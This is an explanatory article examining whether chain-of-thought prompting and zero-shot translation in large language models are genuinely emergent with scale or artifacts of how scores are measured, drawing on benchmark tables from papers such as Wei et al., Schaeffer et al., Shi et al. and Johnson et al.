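# Are chain-of-thought reasoning and multilingual translation emergent abilities or artifacts of measurement?

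## The two abilities and what "emergent" means

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. As developers built bigger models, researchers reported that some skills appeared rather suddenly. For example, small models failed at three-digit addition, while a much larger model of the same design mostly got it right. The researchers called such skills emergent abilities. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, is a standard example, and translation between languages without training examples is often cited as another.

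Researchers disagree about whether these abilities really appear suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from how people score the answers, while the answers themselves improve smoothly. Other groups have used smoother scores and still found jumps. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "emergent", which has several meanings in this literature. Evidence against emergence in one sense may not count against it in another.

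### Tokens, scale and prompts

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. Researchers study the effect of size by training several models that differ in little else. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight such models, each trained at OpenAI on 300 billion tokens. The smallest had 125 million parameters and the largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion.

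"Scale" can mean the number of parameters or the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, put the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs and the full model at about 3 × 10²³. The two measures usually rise together within one family of models, but models from different families can differ in size and still take similar amounts of computation. DeepMind's Chinchilla, for example, has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher and took a similar amount of computation to train.

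The usual measure of a model's progress during training is cross-entropy loss. The loss on a single token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. The loss on a token is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9. Brown and colleagues found that the loss fell along a power law as computation grew, so each tenfold increase in computation reduced it by roughly the same proportion. The smoothness of that curve is a large part of why jumps on particular tasks surprised people.

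After training, a user gives the model a task in a prompt. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains some solved examples (typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments) followed by a new case. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so the examples affect its output only as part of the input.

### A word problem, and two kinds of "zero-shot" translation

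*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced its method with a problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt begins with a solved problem about tennis balls. If the solved problem shows only its answer, the model also gives only an answer, 27, which is wrong. This is direct answering. If the solved problem shows its working (5 balls plus two cans of 3 makes 11), the model also writes out its working (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) and answers 9, which is correct. For the experiments on most of the arithmetic benchmarks, the researchers wrote eight such worked examples by hand.

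They reported that the steps help only very large models, and called the method an emergent ability of model scale. With three-digit addition, a single curve of scores against scale rises from near zero, but the claim about chain-of-thought prompting concerns the gap between two curves, one for each way of prompting the same model. In their survey of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues use a separate rule for this, which counts a technique as emergent if it doesn't help, or does harm, until the model is large enough.

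Translation needs more untangling, because two quite different achievements go by the name "zero-shot translation".

One belongs to dedicated translation systems, which learn from examples of the same sentence in two languages. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a single network on several language pairs and added a marker at the start of each source sentence to name the target language. A network trained on Portuguese-to-English and English-to-Spanish examples could then translate Portuguese directly into reasonable Spanish, although it had never seen those two languages paired. This is called unseen-pair translation. The usual alternative when a pair has no training data is pivot translation, which here means translating the Portuguese into English and then the English into Spanish. Johnson and colleagues called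 the direct route a "surprising benefit" of mixing languages. It was surprising because the network had no examples of that pair, not because of the network's size.

The other achievement is prompted translation by general language models such as GPT-3, which nobody built specifically for translation. A user writes an instruction to translate a sentence from English to French, perhaps with a few examples, and the model continues the text. Here "zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no examples, though the training text may well include French sentences next to their English versions. Brown and colleagues acknowledged this ambiguity. They used "zero-shot" to refer only to the number of examples in the prompt and left open whether the model learns the task on the spot or recognises something from training.

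### How to score an answer

Much of the later argument depends on a few metrics. For example, a system might write "the train departs at nine today" when the reference translation is "the train leaves at nine today".

Exact match gives 1 if the whole output equals the reference and 0 otherwise, so this output gets 0, as gibberish would. Token edit distance is the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the output into the reference. If each word is one token, the distance here is 1.

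BLEU, the standard metric in machine translation, is based on the share of one- to four-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. In the example, 5 of the 6 single words match, as do 3 of the 5 two-word sequences, 1 of the 4 three-word sequences and none of the 3 four-word sequences. BLEU pools these counts over a whole test set, takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the output is too short. Papers usually report it on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU gives partial credit only for matching wording, so "departs" lowers the score even though it is a good translation.

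Token edit distance can also mislead, because it doesn't measure the size of a numerical error. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that if a model gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487, its answer is one token away from the correct 9724 but wrong by 7,000.

For multiple-choice questions, the Brier score measures the squared error between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct answer, so lower is better. With two options, it reduces to the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.49 scores 0.26, and one that gives it 0.51 scores 0.24, so their scores barely differ. If the same models were marked right or wrong on their most probable option, the first would score 0 and the second 1.

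### From Anderson to the threshold sense

The idea came from physics. In *More Is Different* (1972), Philip Anderson argued against the belief that scientists could build up the rest of science from the laws of elementary particles. He wrote that the behaviour of large collections of particles is not a simple extrapolation from that of a few, and that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". He attributed this to broken symmetry, which he described in a retrospective published by the American Institute of Physics (1991) as the ability of a large collection of simple objects to lose its own symmetry and that of the forces acting on it. For example, the laws that govern iron atoms favour no direction, yet a magnetised piece of iron points one way.

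The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2021) applied the idea to AI in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, describing emergence as a qualitative change in behaviour that arises from varying a quantity, as ice melts when the temperature rises. A few months later, in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), he used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale and kept "phase transition" for sharp changes. Much of the later debate lost this distinction. His examples include uranium, where the change is sharp, and the growth of specialisation, which is gradual but still counts as emergence.

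Wei and colleagues took their general definition from Steinhardt and then narrowed it. In their survey, an ability is emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present ...", so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They expected performance to stay close to random guessing up to some critical scale, then rise well above it. They compared this to a phase transition, which combines two terms that Steinhardt had kept separate. A three-digit addition test that Berti and colleagues cite fits this pattern, with accuracy of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

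In this threshold sense, an ability is "emergent" if it is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not foreseeable from the smaller models' scores. The paper that proposed this definition qualified it more than readers tend to remember, noting that the critical scale is not a fixed property of an ability and that better training data might lower it. Near-zero scores in small models show that those scores cannot be extrapolated, but something else about the small models, most obviously their cross-entropy loss, could still have been.

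Schaeffer and colleagues restated the claim that abilities emerge in terms of two properties, sharpness (the ability goes from absent to present seemingly at once) and unpredictability (nobody can say at what scale this will happen). They dispute that model *outputs* change in this way on specific tasks. Their restatement makes the claim easier to test, since one can score the same outputs with another metric and see whether the jump remains. According to the metric explanation, it will not, because the outputs improve smoothly and the scoring creates the jump.

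The restatement fits the curves that Wei and colleagues drew, but it is a bit stronger than their one-line definition, which requires only that an ability be absent in small models and present in large ones. An ability that improves gradually from nothing over a thousandfold increase in scale meets that definition without being sharp. A change can also be sharp but predictable, as when water boils abruptly at a known temperature.

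### A skill nobody trained for

A looser sense of emergence, the untrained sense, hardly depends on curves. A 2021 report by a large group led by Rishi Bommasani, which popularised the term "foundation model", defined emergence as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Steinhardt objected that this definition better describes a self-organising system, but the usage spread anyway. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) lists studies that call numerical understanding, reasoning by analogy and legal reasoning emergent simply because no one explicitly trained the model for them. Even Wei and colleagues come close to this sense at one point in their survey, where they call few-shot tasks unpredictable partly because pre-training does not explicitly include them.

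Whether an ability is emergent in the untrained sense depends on what was in the training data, which is hard to check. In *Position*, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) include emergent properties among five common claims about language models that need more caveats than they get. They note that several studies have found well-known test sets in the text used for training. The word "explicitly" is also vague. Strictly speaking, a model that has read thousands of worked arithmetic solutions on the web has not been explicitly trained to do arithmetic, even though it has seen many examples.

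The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, defends something close to this usage and thinks the dispute over metrics misses what emergence is. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but the ability to recognise a cat belongs to the network as a whole, and no one can infer it from the neurons one by one. For Havlík, that is enough to call the ability emergent. But this holds for nearly everything a neural network of any size learns, so it doesn't help decide whether large models differ in kind from small ones.

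### A change inside the network

Krakauer and colleagues come from complexity science, which studies systems of many interacting parts, and they want a stricter standard. For them, a system shows emergence when it has reorganised so that a new, shorter description is enough to predict its behaviour. In their example of a fluid, one could follow the position and momentum of every molecule, but a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure are enough to predict the flow. Moving to the shorter description is called coarse-graining. Emergence in this sense does not require a sudden jump, and a jump is not enough to establish it. A computer program that works only once its last piece is in place goes from useless to useful in one step, but they do not consider that emergence.

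In a fluid, the parts are simple and alike, and order comes from their interaction. Language models raise a further difficulty because training adjusts each parameter individually to fit text that is already full of structure, so an impressive performance may be no more than what training put there. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that outward behaviour can't settle whether an ability is emergent, and that researchers have to examine the model's internal workings.

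One candidate they discuss is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal Othello moves that formed an internal representation of the board. They are unsure it qualifies, because another study described that representation as a large bag of heuristics, and they find only weak evidence that the network relies on it to choose legal moves. Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard and judge that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested against it. They add that the metric dispute concerns only benchmark curves. Settling that dispute in favor of either side would not by itself establish emergence in this sense.

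People have called the two abilities emergent in different senses. The claim about chain-of-thought prompting is explicitly about a threshold, since the steps improve performance only above a certain scale. Unseen-pair translation fits the untrained sense, because its discoverers were struck that the system had not been trained on that pair. Prompted translation fits both senses. Steinhardt used GPT-2 and GPT-3 as an example of how few-shot skills, including translation, appeared only at large scale and without anyone training for them. The metric explanation therefore applies directly to chain-of-thought prompting and prompted translation. It hardly applies to unseen-pair translation, because the original claim did not involve a curve of performance against scale.

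## The claim that chain-of-thought reasoning appears only in large models

Wei and Zhou (2022), who introduced chain-of-thought prompting, wrote in *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* that its benefits "only materialize" at around 100 billion parameters. Six months later, in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, Wei and Tay (2022) listed it among the prompting strategies that work only in sufficiently large models. They added that nobody had explicitly trained the models to reason in steps, so they were claiming emergence in the untrained sense as well as the threshold sense.

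They found that making a model larger barely improved its direct answers to hard word problems, but improved its answers a great deal when it wrote out its steps. In the smallest models, writing out the steps made the answers worse. If this is right, large models can use a method that small models can't, which is a stronger claim than that large models score higher.

### The experiments

Wei and colleagues gave each model the same problems with both kinds of prompt. Direct answering was the baseline, so any difference in score came from the reasoning steps. They used the same eight handwritten examples for every arithmetic benchmark except AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, for which they took four examples from its training set. A problem counted as solved only if the final answer was correct.

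The most important benchmark here is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that take two to eight steps each. The researchers also used four other arithmetic benchmarks, five sets of commonsense questions and two artificial tasks with symbols. They tested three families of models at several sizes: Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and OpenAI's GPT-3. They also tested Google's UL2 and OpenAI's Codex at one size each. These are the GSM8K scores from the final version of the paper.

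| Model | Parameters | Direct answering (%) | With chain of thought (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
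| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |

The largest PaLM model's 56.9% beat the previous best result of 55%, which came from a version of GPT-3 with extra training on such problems and a second model trained to rank its solutions. PaLM used eight examples in a prompt. Wei and Zhou's blog post gives 58% because that figure includes the use of an external calculator to redo the arithmetic in the model's chain of thought. The final paper gives 58.6% for that variant.

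All three families show a small loss in the smaller models and a gain in the larger ones. But the curves have only five points for LaMDA, four for GPT-3 and three for PaLM. The GPT-3 curve is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used these models through OpenAI's commercial service and could only presume their sizes. The largest one, text-davinci-002, also had a later version number than the other three, so it may differ from them in more than size.

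The 100-billion figure is also imprecise. Chain-of-thought prompting tripled the score of PaLM with 62 billion parameters and left the score of UL2, with 20 billion, about the same. Nobody tested a PaLM model between 8 and 62 billion parameters, or a LaMDA model between 8 and 68 billion, so the point at which the prompting starts to help on GSM8K could lie anywhere in those ranges. Still, *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022), a survey, states without qualification that the method brings no gain below 100 billion parameters.

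### Flat curves that turned upward

MultiArith, a subset of another arithmetic benchmark, is a more striking example than GSM8K. Its problems need several steps. When the five LaMDA models answered directly, they scored 5.8, 5.8, 5.2, 8.7 and 7.6%, from smallest to largest. Those scores alone would suggest that LaMDA's size hardly matters for such problems. With chain-of-thought prompting, the same models scored 1.5, 1.8, 2.4, 32.4 and 44.9%. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored 7.3% when it answered directly and 73.7% with chain-of-thought prompting.

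The contrast is even clearer in one of the symbol tasks, where the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". The worked examples used two-word names, and the researchers then tested three-word names, which take one more step than any example showed. Models of every size failed almost completely when they answered directly. With a chain of thought, all models of up to 8 billion parameters scored zero, the two largest LaMDA models scored 0.8% and 34.4%, and the two largest PaLM models scored 59.6% and 94.8%.

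Wei and colleagues concluded from results like these that direct answering gives only a lower bound on what a large model can do. Suzgun and colleagues likewise found in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022) that chain-of-thought prompting made performance rise with model size on some tasks where the curve had been flat. This matters for the threshold view because a flat curve might otherwise mean that more scale would never help with the task. This evidence suggests that the larger models had gained abilities that the usual prompt failed to bring out.

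The gains also depend on the task needing several steps. On the easiest arithmetic subset, where one operation is enough, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% with or without chain-of-thought prompting.

The researchers also tested whether the reasoning steps themselves improve the answers. A longer output gives the model more computation before it answers, which could alone explain the gain, so they had the model write a row of dots as long as the equation the problem required. On GSM8K, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters then scored 6.4%, about the same as its 6.5% for direct answering and well below its 14.3% with a chain of thought. It scored 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer, so the examples don't help merely by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. When two other members of the team wrote their own worked examples, the model scored 15.5% and 17.6%. The effect therefore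 doesn't depend on one person's wording, at least in a model of that size.

The researchers read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model to see what larger models do better. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the problem, 18 to a missing step and 7 to other faults. In one problem, someone cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The 62-billion model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The 540-billion model converted the length to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8. Across the 45 problems, the larger model corrected a substantial share of the errors of every type. This fits with several skills improving with size, but it hardly suggests that a single new ability appears suddenly. The researchers thought the effect probably combined several abilities, including arithmetic, understanding the question and staying on topic.

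"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also reports results that fit the threshold view badly. With chain-of-thought prompting, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model's accuracy rose from 2.6% to 18.8% at joining the last letters of two-word names, and from 55.1% to 75.2% at judging whether sentences about sports are plausible. The claim that small models don't benefit from chain-of-thought prompting therefore holds better for hard arithmetic than for reasoning in general.

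### A separate rule for techniques

For a technique, the survey by Wei and colleagues compares the model with itself instead of with random guessing. Suppose $D(N)$ is the score of a model with $N$ parameters when it answers directly, and $C(N)$ is its score with a chain of thought. The technique is emergent if there is some size $N^*$ such that

$$C(N) - D(N) \le 0 \text{ for } N < N^*, \qquad C(N) - D(N) > 0 \text{ for } N \ge N^*.$$

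LaMDA meets this rule on GSM8K, since the difference is negative in its three smaller models and positive in the two larger ones. It doesn't meet the rule on the letter task with two-word names, where the steps helped at every size.

A technique can count as emergent under this rule without the sharp jump that Schaeffer and colleagues dispute. If one curve starts a little below the other and climbs steadily but more steeply, the two will cross, and the technique will qualify even though neither curve bends.

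The survey lists the scale at which each ability emerged. Four of its entries concern chain-of-thought prompting.

| Use of chain of thought | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts) | PaLM | 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
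| Multilingual chain of thought | PaLM | 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ |

These figures depend on which model sizes the developers built. PaLM's entry, for example, could only be 8, 62 or 540 billion parameters. The four entries agree fairly well, within a factor of about three on either measure of scale, but this is partly because the model families had similar gaps in the middle of their size ranges.

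*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) replaced the worked examples in the prompt with the sentence "Let's think step by step", placed before the answer. On GSM8K, this raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7%, not far below the 46.9% it reached with eight worked examples. On MultiArith, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. A fixed sentence can't teach a model how to solve a word problem, so these results support the view that the prompt brings out an existing ability to produce useful reasoning steps.

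Wei and colleagues also list a technique that helps models with as few as 40 million parameters. Developers train LaMDA models to write out the intermediate results of eight-digit additions. The LaMDA model in the list's entry for word problems is 1,700 times larger. Addition is a much narrower task, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that small models can benefit from intermediate steps if developers train them to write the steps, and that the large threshold applies to getting the steps from a prompt alone. All these thresholds describe the models of 2022, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the necessary size has been shrinking as developers train models to use intermediate steps.

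### Word problems in eleven languages

The multilingual entry involves both chain-of-thought reasoning and translation. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi et al., 2022) introduced MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems that professional translators put into ten languages, including German, Chinese, Bengali and Swahili. A model that solves these problems has to understand the language as well as do the arithmetic.

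They compared four ways of answering. The model could answer directly, write its steps in the language of the question, or write them in English. In the fourth, Google Translate turned the question into English before the model saw it. These are the average scores over English and the ten other languages.

| Way of answering | GPT-3, text-davinci-002 (%) | PaLM, 540 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
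| Direct answer | 11.7 | 18.6 |
| Steps in the language of the question | 26.4 | 48.1 |
| Steps in English | 31.6 | 51.3 |
| Question translated into English first | 45.6 | 55.0 |

Translating the questions into English first helped PaLM only a little. It scored 46.4% on Bengali problems when it reasoned in English, although Bengali made up only 0.006% of its training text. To do this, the model has to express the content of a Bengali question in English, which is close to prompted translation, though nobody scored it as translation.

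GPT-3 improved a great deal once the questions were in English, so language was a larger part of the difficulty for that model. But part of the gap comes from the set-up. GPT-3 could take only 2,048 tokens of input, and its tokens are shorter fragments in some languages, so its prompts in Russian, Thai, Telugu and Bengali had room for only one worked example instead of six. PaLM's score dropped from 48.1% to 38.9% when it was given only one example.

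To test the effect of size, Shi and colleagues gave three PaLM models worked examples in the language of each question. The models averaged 4.0% with 8 billion parameters, 20.0% with 62 billion and 48.1% with 540 billion. In Swahili, they scored 2.4%, 9.6% and 35.2%. All three models were trained on the same amount of text in each language, so extra Swahili can't explain the improvement. The researchers called multilingual reasoning emergent because neither PaLM nor GPT-3 solved a substantial share of the problems below a certain scale.

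The results only weakly support the survey's claim that multilingual chain of thought emerges at 62 billion parameters. Each PaLM model is roughly eight times the size of the one before, and the score rose by 16 points and then by 28. A curve that climbs steadily from near zero could pass through the same three values. The special rule for techniques doesn't settle the matter either, because the researchers reported direct answers only for the largest models. Without that baseline for the two smaller PaLM models, we can't tell whether the steps helped or harmed them.

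### The argument from harm in small models

In 2023, Jason Wei, lead author of both the chain-of-thought paper and the survey, replied to the metric explanation and other criticisms in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, published on his website. It ends with chain-of-thought prompting as an example of a qualitative change. Small models do worse with chain-of-thought prompting than without it, and large models do much better. Wei thinks small models get confused because they can't keep up a long chain of reasoning, while larger ones reason more reliably.

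Wei points to a method that changes from harmful to helpful as models get larger, which is a better argument than a steep curve. If large models were simply better at everything, one might expect the reasoning steps to help small models too, just less than they help large ones.

Chain-of-thought prompting often lowers small models' scores, but not always. On GSM8K the loss is at most about two points, in models that solve fewer than 5% of the problems with or without it. Some losses on other tests are larger, such as the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model's drop from 13.5% to 3.9% on the one-operation problems. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM model lost slightly on GSM8K but gained on all four other arithmetic benchmarks. The researchers didn't report whether differently worded examples would have reduced the harm in small models, since they published those checks only for large ones.

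Chain-of-thought prompting may lower small models' scores partly because the models fail to give an answer. On AQuA, where each question has five options, guessing would score about 20%. The smallest LaMDA model scored 23.5% when it answered directly and 8.3% with a chain of thought. A model that reasoned badly but still picked an option should have scored near 20%, so this one probably often failed to pick any. When Wei and colleagues read the outputs, they found that small models often repeated themselves or never reached an answer that the researchers could extract. Failing to finish is still a real weakness, but a more mundane one than an inability to reason.

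The researchers scored both prompts in the same way, so a strict metric alone doesn't explain why the order of the two curves changes. Smooth improvement in the accuracy of each step might explain it, because a single wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. Writing out a long chain would then reduce accuracy for a model that often makes mistakes but improve it for one that rarely does.

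## The claims made for translation without training examples

The case for chain-of-thought prompting is based on curves that compare small models with large ones. Johnson and colleagues had no such curve in 2016 when they reported translation between language pairs that had no examples in the training data. They wanted to serve Google's 100 or more languages without building a separate system for every pair.

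### A pair the network had never seen

Translation networks of that period had an encoder, which turned the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which wrote the translation piece by piece. A mechanism called attention connected them by giving more weight to the parts of the source sentence that mattered most for the next piece. *A Comprehensive Survey of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Dabre, Chu and Kunchukuttan, 2020) describes an early multilingual design in which each language had its own encoder and decoder, and the languages shared little more than the attention. Johnson and colleagues used one network for all languages, with a single vocabulary of about 32,000 word fragments. Their only change to the data was the marker for the target language. The source language was not marked, so the network had to infer it from the words.

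The main test compared two networks of the same size. One learned only Portuguese to English and English to Spanish. The other also learned English to Portuguese and Spanish to English. These are the BLEU scores for Portuguese to Spanish.

| System | Portuguese–Spanish examples in training | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system, through English | none | 28.99 |
| Neural systems, through English | none | 30.91 |
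| Neural system for this pair only | all available | 31.50 |
| Two-direction network | none | 21.62 |
| Four-direction network | none | 24.75 |
| Four-direction network after further training | a small amount | 31.77 |

The researchers had expected the direct route to fail completely, so even a score of 21.62 surprised them. An earlier team with the same goal had succeeded only after an extra round of training on sentences its own network had generated.

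The result is more modest when compared with the alternatives. Pivot translation beat the better of the two networks by six points, although it took twice as long. The four-direction network closed this gap and slightly outperformed the single-pair system after training on roughly a tenth of the examples that system had used.

The four-direction network did three points better than the two-direction one, even though its extra directions were the reverse of those the test needed. Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned an interlingua, a representation of meaning that doesn't depend on the language. But the four-direction network may simply have learned to follow the target-language marker more reliably. In the two-direction training data, Portuguese sentences always carried the marker for English, and English sentences always carried the marker for Spanish,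 so the network could have largely ignored the marker. With four directions, an English sentence could go into either Spanish or Portuguese, and only the marker showed which.

Results for other pairs varied a lot. From Spanish to Japanese, two unrelated languages, direct translation scored 9.14 BLEU and pivot translation 18.00. Another network, trained to translate between English and each of Belarusian, Russian and Ukrainian, scored 56.53 from Belarusian to Russian but only 16.73 from Ukrainian to Russian, although all three languages are closely related. A new network that also trained on those pairs scored 82.50 and 30.53. BLEU scores from different test sets aren't strictly comparable, but this wide spread suggests that success depends heavily on the pair and its data.

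Johnson and colleagues varied model size in one experiment, training networks with 255, 367, 499 and 650 million parameters on the same twelve translation directions. They compared the sizes only on those directions, where the average shortfall against single-pair systems shrank steadily as size increased, from 1.72 BLEU points to 0.76. The Spanish–Japanese score comes from this group of networks, but it is a single score, so the paper doesn't show how translation of unseen pairs changes with size. The skill is also only partly untrained, since the researchers trained the networks to translate from Spanish and into Japanese, and designed a marker that could request any combination.

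### Sentences that clustered and sentences that stayed apart

A shared representation of meaning would explain how the network can combine translating from one language with translating into another when it learned the two separately. To look for such a representation, the researchers used a network that had learned to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean. They took 74 sentences in all three languages and had the network translate each version into the other two. This gave 444 translations, including some between Japanese and Korean, which the network had never seen paired.

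At each step, they recorded the context vector, a weighted summary of the source sentence that the decoder uses to choose the next fragment. They then plotted all 9,978 vectors in three dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar vectors close together. The vectors mostly clustered by meaning. For example, one cluster held the vectors for translations of a sentence about the altitude of the stratosphere, whatever the source language. If the network had handled each language separately, one would expect the vectors to cluster by language.

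The result was different for a network trained only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish. When the researchers plotted its translations of 153 sentences, one large region contained mainly Portuguese-to-Spanish translations, separate from those in the trained directions. Other Portuguese-to-Spanish translations fell among the trained directions, but the ones that lay apart tended to have lower BLEU scores. Across sentences, the correlation between BLEU and distance from a trained direction was −0.42, so distance accounts for about 18% of the variation in BLEU.

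This evidence comes closer than benchmark scores to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for, because it concerns the network's internals. But a plot shows only where the vectors lie, not whether the network needs them there to translate. The separated region also suggests that the network can translate between an unseen pair of languages to some degree without fully shared representations.

The networks had other skills that nobody had trained them in. One had learned to translate Japanese and Korean into English without ever seeing the two mixed, yet it correctly translated a sentence that began in Japanese and ended in Korean. On some other mixed sentences, the networks copied parts of the source. When the researchers blended the markers for two target languages in gradually changing proportions, the output usually switched abruptly from one language to the other at around the halfway point,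 with no change in scale.

### GPT-3's translation curves

Prompted translation first appeared in GPT-2. OpenAI had filtered that model's training text to keep only English, but about 10 megabytes of French slipped through, and Brown and colleagues report that the model could translate between French and English to some extent. OpenAI kept other languages in GPT-3's training text, where they made up 7% of the words. *MT Weekly GPT 3* (2020), a post on a machine-translation blog, called GPT-3's translations surprising because 93% of its training text was English. But the same post puts the rest at 21 billion words, which is still a lot of text.

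The results were surprising because the models had not been trained to translate. Averaged over six directions between English and French, German or Romanian, the largest model scored 22.0 BLEU from an instruction alone, 29.6 with one example in the prompt and 33.8 with 64. With 64 examples, it beat earlier systems trained without paired sentences by about 5 points when translating into English. It did less well when translating from English, especially into Romanian. Brown and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the model split text into tokens using a method OpenAI had developed for almost entirely English text.

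They report a "smooth trend of improvement with model capacity" for every language pair and every way of prompting. Their appendix gives the scores of all eight models. The table shows two of the six directions, rounded to whole BLEU points.

| Parameters | Romanian to English, instruction only | Romanian to English, 64 examples | English to German, instruction only | English to German, 64 examples |
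|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 350 million | 3 | 21 | 2 | 12 |
| 760 million | 3 | 26 | 2 | 15 |
| 1.3 billion | 3 | 29 | 2 | 17 |
| 2.7 billion | 16 | 33 | 13 | 21 |
| 6.7 billion | 8 | 35 | 9 | 23 |
| 13 billion | 20 | 37 | 10 | 27 |
| 175 billion | 20 | 40 | 25 | 30 |

With 64 examples, the scores rise from each model to the next, by fairly small amounts after the second model. With only an instruction, four models stay at 2 or 3, the fifth jumps to 16 and 13, and the sixth falls back, so the rise is not smooth. The other language pairs show the same gap between prompts. For a GPT-3 model of about 1.3 billion parameters, *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) lists scores between 2.4 and 3.6 across the six directions with only an instruction, and between 10.3 and 27.0 with a single example.

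The drop at 6.7 billion parameters can't mean that the larger model was worse at translating, because it did better than the 2.7-billion model when given examples. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. The instruction-only prompt is a question about what a sentence's translation is. In the other prompts, each example is a sentence, an equals sign and the translation, which leaves little doubt about what should come next. A model that can translate may still continue the question with something other than a translation. The instruction-only scores therefore seem to measure both how well the model translates and whether it responds to the question with a translation.

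Brown and colleagues made no threshold claim about translation, but someone could build one from the instruction-only scores. Random text gets a BLEU score near zero, and four models stay near that floor before the scores rise. Apart from the dip, this looks like the pattern Wei and colleagues describe. A threshold claim is harder to build from the scores with 64 examples, because only the smallest model is near the floor and there is no flat stretch to extrapolate from. Any threshold would lie between 125 and 350 million parameters, whereas the lowest entry for a few-shot task in the survey's main list is 7.1 billion. BLEU may distort the shape of both curves, but it can't be the only reason they differ, because both use it.

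By 2022, general models had come close to the best dedicated systems on some language pairs. *Prompting PaLM for Translation* (2022) compared PaLM with those systems using BLEURT, a metric that uses a trained model to rate each translation against a reference. When translating into English, PaLM matched the best system from French and trailed it by 1.0 point from German and 2.3 from Chinese. It fell slightly further behind when translating from English into those languages. Human evaluators found its translations about as fluent but less accurate, mostly because it left things out. These results don't show whether the ability arrived suddenly.

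### The Bengali claim

In a 2023 broadcast, Google claimed that one of its models had learned to translate Bengali with little prompting. Critics replied that the model's training data contained Bengali.

The claim was that the model had a skill it hadn't been trained in. That claim rested on what people expected from the model's training, not on a comparison with smaller models, so no scaling curve could support or refute it. The critics' reply therefore matters more here than any choice of metric. If the model had already learned from Bengali text, a few prompts drew on that earlier learning and didn't teach it the language.

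A language can make up a tiny share of a model's training data and still give it plenty of text to learn from. Shi and colleagues report that Bengali made up 0.006% of PaLM's training text, and Wei and colleagues' survey puts the total at 780 billion tokens. The Bengali text therefore came to about 47 million tokens, more than 20,000 times what fits in a GPT-3 prompt. The figures would differ for a model with other training data.

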